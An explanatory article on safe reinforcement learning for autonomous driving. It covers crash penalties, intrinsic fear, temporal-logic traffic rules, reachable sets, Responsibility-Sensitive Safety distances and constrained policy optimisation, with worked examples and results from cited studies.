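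Hints in the reward about how to drive, which researchers call *reward shaping*, give the car more frequent feedback, but the policy that scores highest may no longer be the one that drives best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a designer has to choose one of them deliberately.

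### Intrinsic fear

A designer can also have the program learn which situations lead to disaster. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* to address a problem that no penalty solves, however large. As a DQN improves, it crashes less often, and new experience pushes the old crashes out of its replay memory. The network then forgets that those situations were bad, returns to them and crashes again. Their example is a car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

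They demonstrated this with a game in which a player on a hill steps left or right. Standing higher up earns more points, but a player who goes over the top falls off and the game ends. The solution is to walk up close to the edge and then turn back. A DQN learned this quickly, but then started always walking uphill.

Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*. Whenever the program ends in a catastrophe, it stores the last few states before it in a danger list, and it stores earlier states in a safe list. The program never deletes anything from the danger list, which stays short because catastrophes are infrequent. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both lists and learns to estimate F(s), the probability that state s will soon lead to catastrophe. The DQN then learns from the target

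r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. With this change, the program stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried three Atari games. In Asteroids, the fearful DQN scored more and died less often. In Seaquest it scored more but died about as often as before, possibly because risking a life was worth the points.

Results depended on how many states before each catastrophe went on the danger list. In a pole-balancing task, a list covering only the last five steps sometimes failed, because by then the pole was already bound to fall. Twenty steps worked better. A car at 20 m/s that makes ten decisions a second and takes 2.9 seconds to stop would need a list covering at least the last 29 steps. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) applies a related idea to driving by training a network to estimate the risk of collision several steps ahead, so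 that the planner can revise a movement while there is still time to brake.

Intrinsic fear is a good remedy for forgetting, but it does little to address the variance argument. The fear model is trained only on catastrophes that have already happened, so the car still has to crash in each new way before the model can learn to predict that kind of crash. Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear penalty lowers average reward only slightly, as long as the best policy rarely comes within a few steps of catastrophe. That condition fits a hill with one dangerous edge better than a two-lane road, where even an excellent driver is often a second away from hitting oncoming traffic.

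### Practising the rare cases

If accidents are too rare, the program could train on the recorded ones more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this by drawing catastrophes from the replay memory more frequently, but their program did no better than the ordinary DQN. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) had more success with a network that learned from examples, training it only on those where it made its largest errors. The network then drove more safely in rare situations but somewhat worse in common ones.

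A simulator can produce new accidents, which replaying old ones cannot do. If it makes accidents a million times more common, so that they happen in one run out of a thousand, the program can compensate by counting each one as a millionth of an accident. The average return stays the same, and in the ideal case the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 31,600 to about 32. This answers the lemma, but it requires knowing how likely each accident was originally, so the designer needs an accurate model of how other people drive. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) trains an adversary to steer a simulation towards rare failures, but uses it to measure how often a finished policy fails, not to train a better one.

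### What crash rate would a reward accept?

In practice, designers have set penalties far below what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the return of three imaginary drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked.

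Almost anybody would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, for example, gives one point per metre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car scores 501 points for crashing halfway along a 1 km route and 0 for staying parked. Their estimate leaves out discounting, but including it would hardly help, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the points earned on the way.

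For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If a successful drive happens with probability q, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = q·G(success) + (1 − q)·G(crash)

and G is the return. One of these papers, by Isele and colleagues, is about crossing junctions. Success is worth 0.8 in total, a crash −10.1 and staying parked −1, so q is about 0.835. A car that crashed on one crossing in six would score as well as a car that never moved. That is one crash every 110 m.

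The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. (The appendix gives the crash a return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The 1.02 km figure uses the full penalty, which makes the return about −2,342.) Knox and colleagues compared these figures with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still break even.

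The test measures how much crashing a reward permits, and a car trained with that reward may crash less. In all nine cases a successful drive scores higher than a crash, so a car that can easily avoid crashing still scores more by doing so. One of the nine papers is about a racing game, where crashes matter less. The figures also depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but those assumptions are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

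More recent work still uses small penalties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s, the largest possible penalty is 3 points, equal to the reward for reaching 12 waypoints. If C is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the run, so the car earns no further rewards.

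### The car that stands still

Researchers keep penalties low because a large one can teach a car not to drive at all. If a beginner crashes in half its attempts and receives 1 point for a successful drive and −1,000 for a crash, driving is worth about −500 points on average, while standing still is worth 0. The car learns to stand still, and because it no longer drives, it never discovers that it could have improved. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a reward based only on avoiding collisions made the car too cautious, so the designers added a reward for speed.

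A penalty for delay can cause the opposite failure. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a car that waits ten seconds behind an obstacle loses about as many points as it would by hitting it. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by not penalising a car that runs out of time, since it may have had good reason to wait at a junction.

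A car can learn to stand still even without a large penalty. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA with the reward from an earlier system, Roach, which gives the car points at every step for having the right speed, position and heading. At a red light the right speed is zero, so the car gets points for waiting. Some cars learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. When Jaeger and colleagues averaged each update over four times as many steps, the car did not drive at all on many routes.

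The replacement reward gives points only for progress along the route, up to 100 in total, and gives fewer when the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 more point. This penalty is small so that an untrained car doesn't score worse by driving than by standing still. Most of the deterrent comes from losing the points for the rest of the route, so the total loss shrinks from 91 points for a crash after 10% of the route to 2 points for a crash after 99%.

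The trained car had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. It had also trained on 30 times as much experience, so the improvement can't be credited to the new reward alone. However, Jaeger and colleagues found that the old reward stopped working with the larger updates that made so much training practical. A planner with hand-written rules still scored higher overall, but it used inside information about the test scenarios.

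Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, until it reflects how bad a crash really is. Lipton and colleagues similarly increased λ, the weight on their fear penalty, gradually from zero. This could keep an untrained car from learning not to drive at all. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, but on a real road the penalty would be lowest while the car was driving at its worst.

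## How are "stay out of that area" and "do not hit that object" turned into rules a car can check?

A car can check a rule only if it is written in terms of quantities the car can measure or predict. These rules are simpler for fixed hazards, such as a verge or a closed lane, than for moving ones.

### A closed area as a set of forbidden states

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, a system that checks driving manoeuvres suggested by a large language model, use a definition that suits any hazard. Let occ(x) be the patch of ground that the car's body covers in state x, and let O be the ground that is off limits. The forbidden states are all those in which the two overlap:

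F = { x : occ(x) ∩ O ≠ ∅ }

Lin and colleagues write this for obstacles that may move, so O can change at every time step. A hazardous region is the simpler case in which O stays the same.

The definition uses the car's whole body because a car can leave the road while its centre is still well inside. The car in section 1, 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane, had 0.9 m to spare on each side. If it is 4.5 m long and has turned by 10 degrees, its front corner reaches 1.28 m sideways from its centre, which leaves only 0.52 m. A distance check at the road edge therefore has to include the heading θ:

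|d| + (w/2) cos θ + (l/2) sin |θ| ≤ W/2

where d is the distance from the middle of the lane, w and l are the car's width and length, and W is the width of the lane.

A map supplies the other fixed regions. Lin and colleagues use one that divides each lane into short pieces with left and right boundaries, and they count a car as being in a lane if its body overlaps any of that lane's pieces. This test detects any overlap with the oncoming lane, but it is too weak to keep a car within its own lane, because a car straddling the line still counts as being in the lane it is leaving. Their formula for following a lane, as printed, has this weakness. A stricter rule would forbid any overlap with the ground outside the lane.

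A map won't show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, so the car has to detect the closure itself or receive a message about it. If the closure is marked by a row of cones 10 m apart, the program has to infer that the whole area behind them is closed, because the gaps are wide enough to drive through. It has to do this early, since a car at 20 m/s that takes a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 m to stop. Until the program adds the closed area to O, a learning car could try a lane change into it and pass every check.

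### Writing a traffic rule in temporal logic

A stop sign can't be expressed as a forbidden region, because the car may cross the line as long as it has stopped first. Rules about the order of events need *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, write the rule for a stop sign as

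G( in_stop_region ⇒ ( in_stop_region U has_stopped_in_stop_region ) )

G means "at every moment", ⇒ means "if … then", and U means "until". So whenever the car is in the stop region, it must stay there until it has stopped. A car that enters at step 40 and stops at step 55 has satisfied the rule and may drive on. A car that leaves the region at step 52 without stopping breaks the rule at that step.

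Lee and colleagues used such formulas to train a simulated car at a junction. Breaking one ended the episode with a large negative reward. They added formulas for individual manoeuvres, for example to forbid driving too close to the vehicle ahead. After 100,000 training steps, the policy for stopping succeeded in 94 of 100 test episodes on average with the added formulas and in 46 without them. For lane keeping, the figures were 75 and 16. Some of the added formulas were unrelated to safety (one forbade standing still, to encourage exploration), so part of the improvement probably came from clearer feedback about the task.

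Used this way, a formula ends the episode only after the car has broken the rule, much like El Sallab and colleagues' off-track rule. The same formula could instead help a separate check block an action before the car takes it, or supply a safety cost that training keeps under a limit.

The stop-sign formula doesn't specify how long the car must stand still, so stopping for a tenth of a second would satisfy it. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), plain temporal logic is unsuitable for expressing durations, and researchers instead use *metric* temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators.

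Researchers have translated only part of the traffic code into rules a car can check. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules in the literature. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the existing German work as covering selected laws for motorways, dual carriageways and intersections. Lin and colleagues used three rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit.

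The hardest part of the problem can also be evaluating the terms in a formula. Another of Lee and colleagues' rules requires the intersection to be clear whenever the car is in it. The logic is trivial, but someone has to build a system that can tell whether an intersection is clear.

### Where might the other road user be?

The simplest measure of danger from a moving object is time to collision, which Abouelazm and colleagues used for their danger penalty. It assumes both vehicles will keep their current speed, so it misses the danger of tailgating. Two cars driving 5 m apart at 20 m/s have an infinite time to collision. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car takes a second to respond, they collide 1.1 seconds after the front car starts braking.

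*Predicted occupancy* replaces this single number with a forecast of the ground the other road user will occupy at each future moment. The forecast usually follows the most likely path. If a pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s, the program marks a patch of ground 3 m ahead of her as forbidden two seconds from now. This assumes that she doesn't stop, turn or start to run.

A *reachable set* avoids that assumption by including every position the road user could occupy. If the same pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, her reachable set after two seconds is a circle with a radius of 6 m. The program needs only the limits of her movement, not her intentions. Matthias Althoff, whose group in Munich developed much of this work, describes the approach in Faszination Forschung's *Looking into the Future* (2022): "we look at everything that other road users could do".

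But the sets grow quickly. After three seconds the pedestrian's circle is 18 m across, enough to cover both lanes and the pavements of an ordinary street, so a car that had to avoid the whole circle could hardly drive past anybody. Researchers keep the sets smaller by assuming that people obey some traffic rules, or by looking less far ahead. In their highway simulations, Lin and colleagues looked 3 seconds ahead with likely paths but only 1.6 seconds with reachable sets.

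They also compute a reachable set for the car itself. The program starts from the car's current state, works out which states the car could reach at the next step while carrying out a given manoeuvre, deletes the forbidden ones, and repeats. If no states are left at some step, the manoeuvre can't be completed safely. In one test, a car was approaching traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 m/s, and the language model had been told to drive faster. The model first suggested accelerating into the lane on the right. The reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds because the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered all of it. The second suggestion, to change lane at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down in the current lane, passed even when the program used full reachable sets for the other vehicles.

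Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so they have to be approximated. Overestimating which states other road users can reach is cautious, but an overestimate for the car itself may include states that the real car could never reach. Lin and colleagues nevertheless overestimate the car's set, treating the car as a point that can accelerate within fixed limits. If the set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty set does not prove that it is possible. A planner still has to find a path inside the set that the car can actually drive, and the car needs a fallback if the planner fails.

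### When no action can prevent the crash

Suppose that a car at 20 m/s is 25 m from a barrier across the whole road. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 29 m to stop, so a crash is already certain. A program that checks only the next tenth of a second for collisions would still let the car continue at 20 m/s for 12 steps, because each step ends short of the barrier.

*Inevitable collision states* gave such situations their name. An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually follows whatever the vehicle does. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which applies the idea to aircraft near mountains, defines the set in a form that also suits cars:

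ICS = { x : for every path η in Γ(x), there is a point s with η(s) in F }

Γ(x) contains all the paths that the vehicle can physically follow from state x, and F is the forbidden set. If at least one of these paths never enters F, x is not in the set of states from which entering F is unavoidable.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5 without a collision, but from there it will hit the object within two steps even if it brakes. The paper's method estimates the risk of each action assuming the vehicle acts as safely as possible afterwards. It therefore rules out keeping the speed at position 3, where braking can still help.

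Another driver can also put the car in such a state, for instance by swerving in front of it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that looking further ahead makes a collision less likely, but no program can check an infinite future one step at a time.

The car can, however, look for a state in which it could stay safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, call regions of such states invariably safe sets. They compute a set slightly smaller than the true one, so that any error excludes safe states rather than admitting unsafe ones. On a motorway, a car could be in such a state while following the vehicle ahead under a cruise controller that has been proved correct. Many researchers also count a stopped car as safe in this sense. *Experimental Validation of Safe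 MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) gives the example of a parked car and adds that it is not responsible for collisions with others. That is reasonable in a car park, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway at night may be in great danger even if it is blameless.

A *safe fallback manoeuvre* takes the car from its present state to an invariably safe one, for example by braking to a halt in its lane. Before the car takes a new action, the program checks whether a fallback would still exist afterwards. If so, the car takes the action and stores the new fallback. If not, it carries out the fallback it already has. As long as the car starts with a valid fallback and other road users stay within the predicted sets, the car always has a fallback and never enters an inevitable collision state, even if it looks only a second or two ahead.

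Overtaking on a two-lane road is difficult for this scheme. At first the car can drop back behind the lorry, and at the end it can pull in ahead, but in between there may be a stretch where it can do neither in time if an oncoming driver behaves unexpectedly. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* defines the start of this stretch as the point of no return and its end as the point of guaranteed arrival. Because any guarantee of safety within the stretch depends on the other driver, the paper's method shortens the stretch before the car sets off.

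### A safe following distance, term by term

The best-known rule for keeping clear of other vehicles is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS gives a precise form to hard limits like those in the planner the same team had proposed a year earlier. It requires that a car never cause an accident, and that it avoid an accident somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another. It does not require that a car never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from hitting it.

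For one car following another, the worst case they allow is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car responds only after a delay, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The distance between them must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car may brake. Take both cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

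- The rear car covers v_r ρ = 20 m during its response time at its present speed.
- Accelerating adds ½ a ρ² = 1 m.
- It is now travelling at 22 m/s, and braking to a halt takes 22² / 8 = 60.5 m.
- The front car also travels while it brakes, which gives back 20² / 16 = 25 m.

The total is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The formula needs to compare only the places where the two cars stop, because the rear car brakes less hard. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the cars might touch in between. With b = 8 and B = 4, the formula gives 1.25 m, yet the rear car gains 3 m on the front car in the first second.

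The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 45.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 26.3 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 102.8 m |

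The third row, which leaves out the acceleration, matches the formula Lin and colleagues use for the German rule on safe distance. At a given speed, the car's own braking affects the distance most, and a designer who overestimates it, for example by ignoring ice, will calculate a safe distance that is too short. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) makes the more general point that safety claims hold only if the mathematical model of the vehicle represents the real one.

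When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front never brakes harder than *B* or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer program that checks proofs to confirm that no collisions occur in this situation.

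For cars approaching each other in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. With the numbers above and equal braking, that is 163 m. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if the distances along the lane and sideways are both too short, so two cars can drive side by side in neighbouring lanes.

The same rule applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, moving 50 cm in total. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person. This is far less cautious than using a full reachable set, because it assumes that the pedestrian will react to the car. For somebody running at 10 km/h, they give a radius of roughly 15 m,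 although the same calculation gives about 5 m.

### Where the rules fall short

A car can obey RSS and still hit somebody. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, and if she steps out when it is too late to brake, under RSS the car is not to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not dart into the road, though a child might. To be sure of stopping for a child who appears 10 m ahead, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² could drive no faster than about 32 km/h. That may be a sensible speed beside a row of parked cars, but under RSS such choices are up to whoever sets the parameters.

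The rules also depend on the car knowing where everything is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe distance to help shape the reward and choose between networks, but it takes the positions and speeds of the other vehicles directly from the simulator. The car's only sensor detects collisions. On a road, small measurement errors would matter. If the front car in the example is travelling at 18 m/s but the sensors measure 20 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of 61.3 m and keeps only 56.5 m. If the sensors miss the front car altogether, the rear car has no distance to check.

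Other road users don't always behave as assumed. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the rear car does only the minimum that RSS requires, they collide at about 23 km/h. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car hits it at about 51 km/h. A rear car that brakes harder than the minimum would do better. Human drivers break the formalised traffic rules often enough that Lin and colleagues left those rules out of one test that compared the system's choices with recorded driving.

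Rules can also contradict each other. In the German town, slowing down avoided a collision, but it no longer worked once Lin and colleagues added their three traffic rules. The car was so fast and so close to the vehicle ahead that it could restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbade, so the program used its fallback and stopped the car. Lin and colleagues resolve this conflict by counting a fallback as a good reason to brake, but each added rule could create another conflict, and somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

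A self-driving car can't assume the worst about everyone else on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why with a junction where a building blocks the view. A hidden car might always be approaching at enormous speed, so a car that allowed for every possibility could never pull out. They therefore let the self-driving car assume a limit on the hidden car's speed.

Even the 56.5 m gap in the example would make merging difficult. To join a motorway between two cars at 20 m/s, the learning car would need nearly 118 m between them: 56.5 m in front, 56.5 m behind, and its own length. If traffic leaves 40 m between vehicles, the car would wait on the slip road until the traffic thinned out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard a gap of 1.5 seconds as already too long for normal motorway driving, and the gap in the example is 2.8 seconds. They want regulators to set the parameters, since shortening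 the gap to make merging easier means assuming that somebody will brake less hard or respond sooner.

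## What changes when safety is a constraint on learning and not part of the reward?

A designer who puts crashes into the reward has to choose a penalty before training and then see how often the trained car crashes. In constrained learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program searches for the penalty that produces it. In OpenAI's 2019 example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, and the program raises the fine until collisions are rare enough.

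Making safety a constraint solves the problem of choosing how much to penalize unsafe driving, but the car can still crash while it learns. In driving simulators, the trained car is sometimes no safer than one trained with an ordinary penalty.

### A budget for collisions

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a safety cost to the states, actions and rewards of section 1. At each step the car receives a reward r and, separately, a cost c, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

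maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit set by the designer. With d = 0.1, the car may average at most one collision in ten episodes. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, so a designer could allow far fewer collisions with pedestrians than with kerbs.

Ray and colleagues proposed treating safety as a constraint as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. They argue that nobody can calculate in advance which penalty in the reward will produce a given level of safety. With a constraint, designers specify that level directly as a limit.

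Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function should at least be easier to reuse, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot's task is. The objection still applies to driving. One of the experiments below, for example, assigns the same cost of 1 to hitting a traffic cone and hitting a car.

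### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − d)

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy network, and λ, the *multiplier*, is a penalty per unit of cost that is never negative. Training alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + α_θ ∇_θ [ J_R(θ) − λ J_C(θ) ]

λ ← max( 0, λ + α_λ (J_C(θ) − d) )

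The policy update adjusts the network to raise the reward minus the penalty. The term λd drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. The multiplier update raises λ if the car exceeds its budget and lowers it if the car is under budget. α_θ and α_λ are the step sizes.

In this made-up example, the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, α_λ is 10, λ starts at 2, and each round of training lasts 100 episodes.

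| Round | Collisions per episode | Over or under budget | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 8.9 |

By the fourth round the car meets its collision limit, but it has had 129 collisions in 600 episodes. A car that stayed within the limit throughout would have had 60.

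Within each round, the car learns from the reward r − λc, which is the ordinary crash penalty of section 3. So a constraint changes how the program sets the penalty, but the car learns from it in the same way. Very rare crashes also still cause the variance problem. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 episodes and the car exactly meets it, about nine rounds in ten contain no collision. The program lowers λ after each of these rounds and raises it sharply after a round with a crash.

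### Damping the swings

λ is a running total of past violations, so in the example it peaks just as the car comes within its budget. While the car stays under budget, λ falls and the car takes more risks, so the collision rate may climb above the limit again. These swings can go on for a long time.

In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy based on the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers used in thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary multiplier update is integral control, since it adds up past errors. Their method adds a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing.

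Suppose the collision rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.30 in one round, with the same budget of 0.1. The ordinary update raises λ by 10 × 0.2 = 2. A proportional term with a gain of 20 adds another 4, which disappears as soon as the violation ends. A derivative term with the same gain adds 5 in the round when the rate jumps. With these terms, the penalty rises much sooner and falls sooner, but it still responds only after the car has started crashing more often.

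### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, instead tries to keep every update within the limit. In each round, the program searches only among policies close to the current one. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how each small change would affect the reward and the cost, then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that should keep the cost at or below d. It checks these estimates before accepting the new policy and takes a smaller step if the policy fails. If the current policy is already over the limit, the program first looks for a change that reduces the cost.

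Suppose a car averages 0.08 collisions per episode and the limit is 0.10. One update would add 5 points of reward and raise the collision rate to 0.13. Another would add 3 points and raise the rate to 0.095. With λ = 10, a Lagrangian method scores the updates at 4.5 and 2.85, so it chooses the first, which breaks the limit. CPO chooses the second because it stays within the limit.

This comes closer to safe exploration than a penalty does, but the guarantee allows small violations and depends on estimates from a limited number of drives. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) reports that approximation errors keep CPO from fully satisfying its constraints in more complicated environments. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that CPO needs more computation than simpler methods because it solves a small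 optimisation problem at every update. An untrained car also starts far over any sensible limit, so CPO first has to bring it under that limit.

### Safety Gym and what came after

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared these methods on the 18 environments of Safety Gym. Each of three simulated robots had to reach a goal, press buttons and push a box, with two levels of difficulty for each task. The layout of the obstacles changed at the start of every episode so that a robot couldn't memorise a route. The researchers trained the robots with PPO and TRPO, two policy gradient methods that limit how far each update can change the policy. They also used Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO.

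The robots without constraints often did their tasks unsafely, so the tasks did involve a conflict between reward and safety. CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods, which contradicted an earlier result. Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, also co-wrote the new benchmark paper. Part of the reason for CPO's worse results may be that it calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so an error in one update doesn't lead to a higher penalty in the next, whereas a Lagrangian method carries λ forward.

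These results are seven years old, but researchers still use the same methods as baselines. *Safety-Gymnasium* includes new implementations of CPO and the Lagrangian methods. *CSPO*, published in June 2026, compares a new method with the Lagrangian version of PPO, the PID version and CPO, among others, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One aim of the new method is to return to the limit faster and with fewer swings after a violation, so the problem that PID control was meant to solve in 2020 is still open.

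### Does a constraint beat a penalty on the road?

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained cars to turn left, go straight on and turn right at a simulated junction without traffic lights, with up to ten other vehicles. Each method had five training runs of 10,000 episodes, followed by 500 test episodes per manoeuvre. Every car lost 50 points for a collision. Some cars also had a penalty for coming too close to other vehicles, and others had a constraint on a safety cost based on predicted collisions.

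With *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an actor-critic method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, the car collided in an average of 13.7% of test episodes with the extra penalty and 12.6% with the Lagrangian constraint. This difference is too small to mean much, because the results varied by about 4 percentage points. On left turns, the two rates were almost equal (17.6% and 17.4%). CPO had the highest collision rate, at 25.9%, compared with 20.9% for PPO with the extra penalty.

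Leng and colleagues' own method did far better, with collisions in 1.6% of episodes. It combines a Lagrangian constraint with an attention mechanism, applied to the surrounding vehicles, and a way to correct individual actions. A network called the *safe critic* estimates the future safety cost of each action, and if the estimate exceeds 0.05, the program changes the action in up to 50 small steps.

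When the parts were tested separately, SAC alone collided in 15.2% of episodes, SAC with the constraint and the correction in 7.6%, and SAC with attention alone in 4.3%. So attention to the right vehicles reduced collisions more than the safety method did. The gap between 12.6% and 7.6% also suggests that much of the safety method's benefit came from correcting actions, which makes it partly a safety filter, the subject of the next section. Even the best car collided in about one crossing out of 60, and the junction had no pedestrians or cyclists.

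Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a better result for a constraint in *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change*. They trained cars in the SUMO traffic simulator on a two-lane road 1 km long, with and without a constraint enforced by a PID-controlled multiplier. In 400 test episodes at the training traffic density, the constrained car had no collisions and the unconstrained car collided in 1% of episodes. In denser traffic the rates were 0.75% and 2.5%, and in lighter traffic neither car collided. The constrained car was also slightly faster on average at all three densities.

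But 1% of 400 episodes is only four collisions. If the cars were equally likely to crash, all four would still fall to the unconstrained car about one time in 16. The two cars also learned from different information. The unconstrained car lost 200 points when it hit something, while the constrained car received a cost of 1 at every step in which the time to collision was below 2.7 seconds. Earlier warning of danger could explain the difference without any help from the constraint, much as near-miss penalties reduced collisions in section 3. (Xu and colleagues print the formula for time to collision upside down, as speed divided by distance. This is probably a writing mistake.)

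The experiment isn't a clean test of PID control either. Xu and colleagues set the limit at zero, so the car can never be below it. They add all three PID terms to the previous multiplier at every update, whereas a standard PID controller uses their sum as the new value. Under the update rule as printed, the multiplier therefore keeps rising even after the dangerous moments stop. They also don't compare their method with the ordinary multiplier update.

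### Crashes while learning

None of these test results shows how often the cars crashed during training. Yan and colleagues measured this in their June 2026 study of motorway driving in CARLA. They compared their own method, which removes dangerous actions before the car can take them, with two DQNs, one trained on speed and collision penalties and the other trained with a Lagrangian constraint. In three of the six tasks, other vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

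| Share of episodes without a collision | Training, penalty | Training, constraint | Testing, penalty | Testing, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 0.0% | 89.5% | 8.6% | 96.9% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Exiting | 0.0% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 0.0% | 79.2% | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 4.7% | 5.7% | 62.0% | 48.7% |
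| Exiting, forced lane changes | 0.0% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 64.2% |

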